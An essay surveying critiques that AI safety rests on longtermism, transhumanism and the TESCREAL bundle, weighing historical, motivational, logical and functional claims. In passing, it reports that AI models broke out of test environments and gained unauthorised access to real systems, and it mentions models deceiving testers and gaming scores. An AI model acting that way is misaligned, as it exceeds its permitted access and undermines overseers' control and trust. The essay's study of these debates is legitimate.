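# Critiques of Longtermism and Transhumanism as the Ideological Basis of AI Safety Research

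## What AI safety, longtermism and transhumanism are, and how the dispute began

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially from misuse and from people losing control of AI systems. It began in the early 2000s as the concern of a few philosophers and bloggers. By 2026, the leading AI companies had safety teams and several governments had set up AI safety institutes. Many of the field's founders also believed in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits.

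Since 2021, a varied group of critics has argued that AI safety still depends on longtermism and transhumanism and shares their faults. They make a historical claim, that the field grew out of these views, and a logical claim, that its conclusions do not hold without them. Biographies of the field's founders can support the historical claim, but settling the logical claim requires examining the field's arguments.

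### What counts as safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the name "Safety Conception" for a broad definition of the field: a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, a study of racial bias in hiring software is safety research, and so is a study of whether a chatbot would help someone make a bioweapon. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked, but often speak and act as though it were false.

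Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers define AI safety narrowly, in terms of catastrophic risk, and they call this the "Catastrophic Conception". Their evidence is how people in the field describe it. Researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine-learning safety in 2021 with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The main reason given for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its designers or users intend. Researchers who hold the narrow view tend to regard work on bias, misinformation, privacy or the private concentration of power as marginal to safety, or as outside it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering,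 since that would exclude philosophical and political work.

Mission statements are weak evidence of what researchers work on, and the paper does not count projects or budgets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it applies to small harms as well as large ones. They base their case for the broad definition on this point. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text in its training data, so separating "social" from "catastrophic" harms divides a single problem. Their practical argument is that the narrow definition automatically gives priority to work on catastrophes, whereas the broad one would do so only if that work reduced more harm than the alternatives, which they suspect it would not. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction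 from AI at ten per cent would expect it to reduce more harm, so changing the definition does not by itself settle what researchers should work on.

AI ethics is the usual name for much of the work that the narrow definition leaves out. It studies harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would include most of AI ethics, but not questions that aren't about reducing harm, such as who may rightly hold power over AI and what justice requires for people whom an AI system has already harmed.

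The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is the best-known figure from AI ethics in this dispute. She co-led Google's ethical AI research team until 2020. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her for writing a paper on the financial cost and environmental impact of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. Google said that she had resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

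### Longtermism, transhumanism and their neighbours

Transhumanism is older than AI safety. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists hope for posthumans, beings descended from or made by people, with capacities far beyond those of present humans. These might be modified biological humans, cyborgs or minds that run on computers. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) cite a 2007 survey of the association's members. Of the 760 respondents, 90 per cent were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp knew of no survey measuring how many people outside the movement accept its premises.

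The rationalist community formed around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who founded the website LessWrong in 2009. Rationalists set out to reason better and began to worry about AI well before most computer scientists did. In 2000 Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as influential in AI safety's development as a research field.

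Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with given resources. According to New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both then at Oxford, started the movement's founding organisation in 2009. The movement's central tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives therefore counts the same as one that is certain to save a hundred. In the movement's early years, this reasoning led effective altruists to cheap, well-tested measures such as mosquito nets against malaria. The same reasoning can also favour a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss.

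Longtermists extend the calculation to everyone who might ever live. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought longtermism to general readers. Strong longtermists hold that the long-term future is the most important moral priority. Estimates of danger link longtermism to AI. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change.

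The same people and donors recur across these groups. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation Open Philanthropy. By Cremer and Kemp's count, it had made $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of that money concerned existential risk. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. These ties are good evidence for the historical claim, but much weaker evidence of what a researcher who joined the field in 2026 believes.

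### The critique from 2021 to 2025

The critique reached general readers in July 2021, when the magazine Current Affairs published *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* by the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Torres described longtermism as a secular religion that excuses the rich from caring about poverty and climate change, because any harm short of extinction looks trivial beside the vast populations of an imagined future. Torres knew the movement from within and had defended the general idea in a book four years earlier. A second Torres essay, *Against longtermism*, was circulating by October and called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

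A more measured attack followed in December, in a paper by two researchers at the field's own institutes, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre. Cremer and Kemp regard the study of global catastrophes as vital but criticise its founding framework, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They argue that this framework rests on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so that adding happy lives makes the world better). They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what its future should contain. In a companion post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that people had argued over whether funders would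 drop them and their institutions. This is one side's account of a private quarrel, but it explains why later critics call the field intolerant of dissent.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous donor in effective altruism, and a US court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. By the end of May 2023 about 350 executives and researchers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Within a week bloggers had tied the statement to longtermism, for example in *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023).

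That year, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including the four described above. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) argued that AI "boosters" and AI "doomers" both came out of this bundle. The label spread quickly, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an advocate of faster AI, put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objected early on that people in one of these movements do not necessarily hold the beliefs of the others.

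### The renewed argument of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, a leading AI company. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, confirms the main facts. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field, and of "gambling with our lives". He also warned that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

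Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men said that current models pose no threat of extinction. Some readers suspected that the warnings were marketing, since a company that warns of its product's power also advertises it. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before any of his shares vested, which counts against that suspicion in his case, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

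Within days, the argument had reached company heads and the US president. The Greek news site Dnews reported in *Ακόμη ένας ερευνητής της ΑΙ προειδοποιεί* ("Yet another AI researcher warns") that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of advanced AI and won support from Altman and Elon Musk, and that President Trump had dismissed the industry's appeals for regulation as a scam.

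Other commentators focused on the people who gave the warnings. The American political site Talking Points Memo noted a Wall Street Journal profile that placed Coxon's formative years in London's rationalist subculture. The site's writer found the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism absurd, and was uneasy that so many of the people who warn of extinction belong to those communities, but conceded that the absurdity of the ideas would not make AI safe. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, discussed the rationalists' history of abusive experiments and race science, on the grounds that the community's alumni were now asking for public trust. Torres also renewed the criticism, describing Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

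Coxon's background supports the critics' account of where AI companies find some of their staff, but it has less bearing on whether he was right. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and those events would be as worrying if a sceptic had reported them. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a psychologist, thinks that extinction scenarios rest on a confused idea of intelligence as a single quantity. Alexander replied that later models are plainly more intelligent than earlier ones and will at some point surpass people, and that his argument needs no stranger premise. He also has to show that greater intelligence could be dangerous, but someone who has never heard of transhumanism could accept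 that too.

### The charges, and who makes them

The critics' case comes down to five charges:

1. AI safety researchers share an ideology with the companies that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Their disagreement about speed hides an agreement about the goal.
2. The hope of creating more intelligent, "superior" beings continues eugenics, the project of improving the inherited qualities of a population.
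3. The field neglects harms that AI already does to Black people and to people in poor countries, and gives its attention to the fears and future of a mostly white and wealthy group.
4. Its members treat social and political problems as technical ones, a habit that critics call technosolutionism, and expect a well-aligned superintelligence to deal with whatever is left.
5. They present contested moral views as neutral analysis of risk, and present as charity a use of money that serves the interests and tastes of its donors.

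Few critics make all five criticisms. Gebru and Torres come closest, and like most prominent critics they write from the political left. Disability scholars mainly object to the transhumanist assumption that it is worse to have a body or mind with fewer capacities. Scholars who draw on Black studies and Black speculative fiction ask whose labour and suffering the promised future requires. Legal scholar Arnett's *Dystopian Dreams, Utopian Nightmares* (2024) begins with a scene from a Marlon James novel in which enslaved children, hidden behind walls and under floorboards, do work that appears to be magic.

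Religious writers have also criticized longtermism. *As an Approach to Ethics, Longtermerism Makes No Sense* (2026) appeared in Science and Culture Today, an outlet of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. The article takes much of its argument from Torres, who objects that longtermism is too much like a religion.

The critics disagree most about what to do about AI. Gebru told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that claims of existential risk are overblown and that companies use them for regulatory capture, meaning that the companies shape the rules that should bind them. She wants the law to hold those companies liable for faulty systems. Advocates of faster AI also think the warnings are overblown, but conclude that governments should leave developers alone. Some of them also criticize the origins of the warnings. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the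 AI panic* faults journalists for failing to mention that rationalists and effective altruists shape the debate about AI risk. The futures magazine Farsight traces the quarrel between these "effective accelerationists" and the effective altruists to a belief they share, that technology will either fulfil humanity's long-term potential or destroy it. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes a different position from all of these critics. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks from AI deserve serious attention, but rejects focusing only on AGI while existing models already need urgent governance. It also finds gaps and weaknesses in longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them to the social and political effects of AI.

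## Four ways a research field can rest on an ideology

The historical and logical claims are two of four things that people may mean when they say that AI safety rests on longtermism and transhumanism:

- Historical: the field's founders held these views.
- Motivational: people join the field, and donors pay for it, because they hold these views.
- Logical: the field's conclusions follow only if these views are true.
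- Functional: whatever anyone in the field believes, its work serves the interests that these views serve.

Critics often make several of these claims at once. On DAIR's website, Gebru and Torres argue that the push for AGI has its roots in eugenics, that eugenicists' attitudes remain widespread among the people behind it, and that those people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Disproving the claim about the roots of AGI would not answer the claim about accountability.

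### What would show each claim

The historical claim needs dated evidence of what the founders believed, and there is plenty. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their worries into a technical agenda. That agenda has five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. All five could arise in a warehouse robot, so the founders' hopes for posthumans may have dropped out as the field moved from philosophy to engineering. Those hopes may still have influenced which problems were chosen, since all five are about faults in a machine's behavior rather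 than who owns it. A critic can use the history to decide where to look for such influence, but needs other evidence to show that it exists.

The best evidence for the motivational claim would be surveys of researchers' reasons, grant records, and what happens when funding disappears. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* calls effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk "foundational" to the field, and describes a typical path into it, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about doing the most good and takes a job at an AI company. The student is imaginary, but the paper presents the story as close to real careers. It also reports that the community was "still going strong" after FTX's charitable fund collapsed. Other longtermist donors remained, so this shows only that the field could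 continue without FTX's money.

If the motivational claim is true, the field may shrink when recruits lose faith in longtermism, and researchers may neglect problems that longtermists find dull. But the motive would not invalidate the field's findings. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters want it. Her motive does not determine whether the position is right.

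One can test the logical claim by writing out an argument for one of the field's conclusions, deleting every premise that only a longtermist or transhumanist would accept, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as arguing that if an AI system's objectives do not fully capture ours, it will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with what we want, so we should prioritise early research on alignment. The premise is a prediction about machines and does not mention posthumans or the far future. But prioritising this research means ranking it above other uses of money, such as malaria nets. A reader who accepts the prediction might still need longtermism to justify that ranking, depending on how likely and how near the catastrophe is.

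If the logical claim were true, refuting longtermism would leave the field's conclusions without support, though it would not prove them false. Longtermism also depends on AI safety, because many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out. Doubts about that danger therefore weaken the practical case for longtermism. When longtermists decide where to donate, they combine a factual premise about the danger of AI with a moral premise about the importance of future people. The reasoning is not circular, and refuting the moral premise would not refute the factual one.

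The functional claim is about effects, regardless of what anyone believes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, argue that speculation about existential risk hinders regulation of the harm AI does now. *Whose Safety?* (2026) offers a mechanism: AI companies publish safety frameworks built around catastrophic harms, those frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and the evaluations influence which research gets funded and published.

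Some evidence suggests that AI safety work does not always serve AI companies. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), MIRI wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and either policy would hurt the leading companies. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) notes that longtermism can motivate criticism of AI or make AGI look necessary for humanity's future. A critic therefore has to name the organisation, the interest it serves and the effect, and compare that effect with what would have happened without the organisation's work. To show that helping the companies is the work's function rather than a side effect, the critic would also have to show that the companies fund or reward the work because it helps them. If they do, that would be a good reason to change who pays for safety research, even if every result were correct.

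### Geuss on the word "ideology"

The philosopher Raymond Geuss made a similar division in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). People who use "ideology" as a criticism mean that a set of beliefs and attitudes is some kind of delusion. Geuss identifies three kinds of properties that could make it one: epistemic (how its beliefs relate to the evidence), functional (what it does in society) and genetic (how it arose, or why people adopt it).

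Geuss lists four mistakes under the epistemic heading. People may present a value judgment as a fact, mistake a social phenomenon for a natural one, mistake one group's interest for everybody's, or fail to notice that a belief is self-fulfilling. Possible examples are easy to find in talk about AI. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable treats the decisions of a few companies as a natural phenomenon. If those companies race because each expects the others to race, their expectation is self-fulfilling.

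This epistemic sense differs from the logical claim. A conclusion that depends on longtermism is not flawed for that reason if longtermism is true. A researcher who has never believed in longtermism can still present a value judgment as a finding.

In discussing function, Geuss distinguishes beliefs that justify an unjust order from beliefs that only help it last. People who think their rulers are too strong and ruthless to resist will leave them in power without believing the rulers deserve it. Similarly, a warning that superintelligence is unstoppable could discourage opposition to AI companies without justifying what they do. Geuss also asks why a harmful function should make a belief a delusion, since harmful beliefs can be true. He answers that people are deluded if they would give up the belief on learning its function. A critic could ask safety researchers whether they would continue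 their work if someone showed them that it mainly helps companies build AGI faster.

The genetic sense covers both the historical and the motivational claims, and Geuss doubts it most. He thinks an unsavoury origin is a reason to examine a belief with unusual care, but not in itself a reason to reject it. He allows one possible exception, for beliefs that people hold only from motives they could not admit to themselves. If they recognised the motive, they would see that they had no reason for the belief. Geuss leaves open whether such beliefs exist.

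### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false because of where it came from. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The post gives the example of smoking bans, which the Nazis introduced. Their origin is irrelevant because overwhelming evidence from elsewhere shows that smoking is harmful.

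The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this fallacy, arguing that by Torres's reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. That is a fair reply to an argument from ancestry alone, but it does not address Gebru and Torres's further claim that the old attitudes survive, which would need evidence about people today.

Origins can still weaken a belief's standing. Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin has no justification for the result. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of such arguments:

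1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth, so it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

The conclusion is about the believer and leaves open whether the belief is true. Klement compares an unreliable process to a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right half the time. One could infer that a belief is false only if the process behind it were wrong more often than chance, and such processes are rare. The first premise is also hard to establish, because the process has to explain the belief so completely that good reasons played no part. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musically talented, as Kahane remarks, but that does nothing to discredit relativity. Someone who came to a belief for a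 bad reason may also have since found good reasons to keep it.

A debunking argument against AI safety would claim that its founders came to fear superintelligence because they belonged to a circle that expected technology to transform or end the world, and that this circle would have held the fear whatever the facts about AI. The field's isolation lends this some support, because a closed circle is slower to discover its mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in leaving academia's baggage behind may have lost some of its strengths.

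However, transhumanists had hoped that superintelligence would bring utopia, so wishful thinking should have made them expect AI to turn out well. *Whose Safety?* reports Gebru and Torres's argument that the movements in the TESCREAL bundle, like Christianity, rely on a dichotomy of utopia and apocalypse. On that view, the fear comes from the same source as the hope. This may explain why the founders came to fear superintelligence, but not why people outside their circle came to share that fear, or why anyone should ignore models that break out of test environments.

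In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people should pay attention to an idea's source when they lack strong evidence for the idea itself. Chemists have enough experimental evidence for the ring structure of benzene that it no longer matters who suggested it or how. Kahane makes a related point about values, arguing that their origins matter most when people have no further reasons to give and can appeal only to intuition. A debunking argument therefore does more to weaken the belief that a posthuman future would be better than ours than to weaken a report that a model deceived its testers. It can also apply to both sides of a dispute. A taste for science fiction might explain why one person believes AI is dangerous, and dislike of Silicon Valley might explain why another dismisses the danger.

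### A test case: correlation and eugenics

Statistics has worse origins than AI safety. Francis Galton, who founded the modern eugenics movement in the 1880s, devised correlation at about the same time. His protégé Karl Pearson developed it further, and the standard measure is called the Pearson correlation coefficient.

The coefficient, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when they vary together. Regression uses it to predict one quantity from the other. If both are in standard deviations from their averages, the prediction is

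predicted *y* = *r* × *x*.

If the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.5, a father who is two standard deviations taller than average can expect a son who is one standard deviation taller than average.

This pull towards the average troubled Galton because it meant that breeding from the most successful people might not produce the population he wanted. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, describes how Galton first blamed the influence of inferior distant ancestors. He then noticed that exceptional children also tend to have less exceptional parents. Ancestry could not explain this, so the data contradicted his theory even though he had a strong motive to keep it.

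The historical claim is true of statistics. Karl Pearson held the Galton Chair of Eugenics at University College London and founded the *Annals of Eugenics*.

Historians disagree about the motivational claim. Clayton argues that Galton and Pearson wanted a method that would make selective breeding seem to follow inescapably from the data. Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, treats Pearson's statistical biology and his eugenics as rival kinds of laboratory work, and quotes a letter from late 1906 in which Galton asked whether Pearson "could be persuaded" to take over the eugenics office. Galton probably would not have needed to ask if the two were a single project. Whatever motivated Galton and Pearson, people who run regressions today have their own reasons for doing so.

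The logical claim fails for the method, because the formula for *r* contains no premise about who ought to have children. A textbook chapter, *The Eugenics History of Statistics*, says the techniques remain mathematically valid. But Pearson's conclusions did not follow from his data. In 1904 he published an analysis of the mental traits of thousands of pairs of siblings, inferred from their resemblance that the traits were inherited, and argued that Britain must change "the relative fertility of the good and the bad stocks". Siblings also share a home, so the correlation does not show that the traits were inherited. Even if they were, that would not establish that Britain should adopt the policy.

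The functional claim is the strongest. Clayton argues that geneticists still define heritability by correlation, and that people use high heritability figures to argue that better living conditions would make little difference, much as eugenicists did. He borrows an example from David S. Moore and David Shenk. In a neighbourhood where every house has flammable paint, only the houses with space heaters burn down. If we calculate this the way geneticists calculate heritability, the heaters account for all the variation in fires and the paint for none, because the paint is the same everywhere. The calculation is correct, but it could mislead a reader about how to prevent fires. However, other researchers use correlation and regression to detect racial discrimination in hiring and lending, so the harm lies in particular definitions and uses. Clayton goes too far when he suggests that the tool's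 purpose was to pass off correlation as causation.

### How far AI safety resembles statistics

Much of AI safety's technical work likewise no longer depends on its founders' beliefs. Anyone can repeat an experiment that shows a model gaming its score, whatever they think of posthumans. Some of the field's terms may also, like heritability, have definitions that carry an old assumption into new work. "Existential risk" is an obvious one to check, since it covers the loss of humanity's future potential as well as extinction.

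The differences between statistics and AI safety mostly favour the critics. People with no interest in eugenics, many of them hostile to it, have tested and reworked statistical methods for more than a century. AI safety is about 25 years old, and several of its founders and early donors are still active in it. The central results about correlation are theorems, whereas the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone is a forecast about machines nobody has built yet. Experiments on present models provide some evidence about that forecast but don't settle it, so by Yudkowsky's own rule, the source of the idea still matters when judging it.

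The theory of correlation also does not rank the problems that people should work on. Many safety researchers do, and they put extinction first. Their ranking depends partly on how likely extinction is, and evidence can change that estimate. It also depends on how much worse it would be to lose all future generations than to lose everyone now alive, which no experiment will decide.

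## The claim that seven movements form one ideology

Critics of AI safety often apply evidence about one group to another. What a transhumanist wrote on a mailing list in 1996 counts against a safety researcher in 2026 only if the two are connected. Gebru and Torres argue that they are, because seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, form a single "bundle" of ideologies. They say this bundle drives the race to build AGI.

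Gebru and Torres made their full case in a paper on the TESCREAL bundle, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024, a year after Torres began using the acronym in magazine articles. They ask why so many people in AI treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they answer that the values behind "much of this goal" come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

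The paper's main target is therefore the AGI race. Gebru and Torres bring in AI safety because organisations that promise "safe AGI" are often building AGI themselves. *Whose Safety?* uses the same argument to explain the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement. That use needs more evidence, because some safety researchers want nobody to build AGI.

### The evidence and the grounds for grouping

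According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's 2025 summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres draw on writings by leading figures in the effort to build AGI, investigative reporting on the projects and money that link their organisations, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are good for tracing origins and ties between prominent people, but they provide little evidence of how common a belief is among ordinary effective altruists or safety researchers.

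Gebru and Torres give four grounds for treating the movements as one bundle:

1. Roots and members: all seven movements have close ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and the same people turn up in several of today's communities.
2. Utopia and apocalypse: the movements tell one story about the future, in which advanced technology brings either paradise or annihilation.
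3. Discriminatory attitudes: the prejudices of the early eugenicists persist in these communities, along with their preoccupation with IQ.
4. Influence: very rich people in the technology industry support these ideologies and pay to spread them.

Gebru and Torres conclude from these similarities that the movements form a single ideology, and then that this ideology is the cause of the AGI race. They accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do.

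Who counts as a member is less clear. In the 2023 article that introduced the acronym to general readers, Torres first defined a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of its ideologies. The second definition is far looser, because a person can be linked to an ideology without agreeing with it. Nearly every longtermist meets it, since longtermism grew out of effective altruism. A critic who uses the second definition to identify members cannot assume that they hold the beliefs the first requires.

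### The seven movements

The dates and most of the descriptions below follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which simplifies the paper for general readers.

| Movement | Central idea | When it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life | The word spread from 1957, organised groups from the late 1980s |
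| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespans should expand without limit, through technology and free markets | Late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a "Singularity", after which change is too fast for people to comprehend | The word dates from 1991 |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | 2010, with Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* |
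| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | 2009, with LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | 2011, with the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Late 2010s |

The seven movements are different kinds of thing. Transhumanists and longtermists hold views about what people should do. Singularitarians start from a forecast, which someone could accept while dreading the outcome. Rationalists and effective altruists form communities around a method, and two people who use the same method can reach opposite conclusions.

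Torres nonetheless describes a line of descent in which transhumanism is the "backbone" and the next three movements are variations on it. In this account, transhumanists then started rationalism, effective altruism is what happens when rationalists turn to ethics, and longtermism came out of effective altruism. The account fits the early movements well but effective altruism badly. Ord and MacAskill started effective altruism's founding organisation in the same year that Yudkowsky started LessWrong, two years before the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the movement's first concern was global poverty. Effective altruists and rationalists later came to share members, donors and a concern about AI, so convergence describes their history better than descent.

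### How the same people came to connect them

The personal ties go back to the Extropians of the 1990s. Bostrom posted on their mailing list, and Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Goertzel also belonged to the movement. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make transhumanism more academically respectable, and Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky went on to found MIRI, originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the investor Peter Thiel became one of its major funders. Goertzel co-edited the first book on artificial general intelligence in 2007. According to Globaia, the researcher Shane Legg had suggested the term.

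Legg then co-founded DeepMind. From 2006 to 2012, people interested in superintelligent machines met at the Singularity Summit conference. After the 2010 meeting, Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Thiel at his mansion and secured an investment. Tallinn also invested early. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which influenced Musk, and Musk called AGI humanity's "biggest existential threat". A year later Musk, Altman, Thiel and others launched OpenAI. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, with early money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

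This is a real network, and it runs through three of the companies that lead the AGI race, but its ties are evidence of different things. Bostrom's years among the Extropians are evidence of what he believed, while Hassabis's visit to Thiel is evidence that he needed money and knew of an investor who liked the idea of AGI.

Globaia's data, which follow a table in the paper, list 18 leading figures across the seven movements. Five of them appear under more than one movement: Bostrom under four, Yudkowsky under three, and MacAskill, Ord and the Extropsians' co-founder Max More under two each. Without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the only links left are between transhumanism and Extropianism, through More, and between effective altruism and longtermism, through MacAskill and Ord.

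The list is short and omits known ties, such as Goertzel's to the Extropians, so it understates the overlap. Gebru and Torres also place Altman and Musk in several of the movements. Still, much of the case for a single community depends on the careers of two men. Both were unusually important to AI safety, so the overlap is more relevant to that field than to a charity that distributes malaria nets.

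### Where cosmism fits

Cosmism is the weakest member of the bundle. Its only representative on Globaia's list is Goertzel, whose book *A Cosmist Manifesto* appeared in 2010, after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had founded their institutes and LessWrong had opened, so it cannot have shaped any of them. The book also contains little that the other movements lack. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls it singularitarian and transhumanist, and Ozy Brennan, who wrote Asterisk's reply to Torres, calls cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism.

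In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the whole movement's roots to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Goertzel's use of the name "cosmism" does not establish that descent, which would require evidence that the Extropians took their ideas from the Russians rather than arriving at similar hopes from science fiction and computing.

Gebru and Torres could drop cosmism without weakening their argument much, since six movements can form a bundle as easily as seven. But its inclusion suggests that a movement could qualify for the bundle with very few members and only a family resemblance to the others.

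### Do people who fear AI and people who promote it share a worldview?

The most consequential part of the thesis is its claim that people who seem to be enemies share an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of advanced AI, by military strikes on data centres if an international treaty requires it. Andreessen says developing AI is a moral obligation. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on existential risk, took a middle position in 2023 when it asked for a six-month pause. Torres argues that all of them see advanced technology as the way to a utopian future and disagree only about how likely the technology is to kill everyone first.

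Some of the evidence for this claim is strong. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough should survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". His answer strongly suggests an interest in space settlement. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development and founded the AI company xAI in the same year.

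Scholars with no stake in the acronym have found a similar pattern. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) calls experts who think AGI is near "transformationalists". They argue in public about when it will come and whether it will be good or bad, but they share assumptions about how technology progresses and where history is heading, and the paper traces many of these to the singularitarians. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* instead groups people as "up wing" if they expect technology, especially technology that enhances or produces intelligence, to carry humanity past its disputes about politics and values. Both accounts support Torres's claim that optimists and pessimists share common ground. Neither requires seven movements, since the first relies on a single historical source and the second on a single commitment.

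Brennan accepts that the movements have common ground and thinks the label is useful for pointing it out. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. An outsider could read either without noticing these premises. Brennan compares this to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both want citizens to vote and be free to criticise their rulers.

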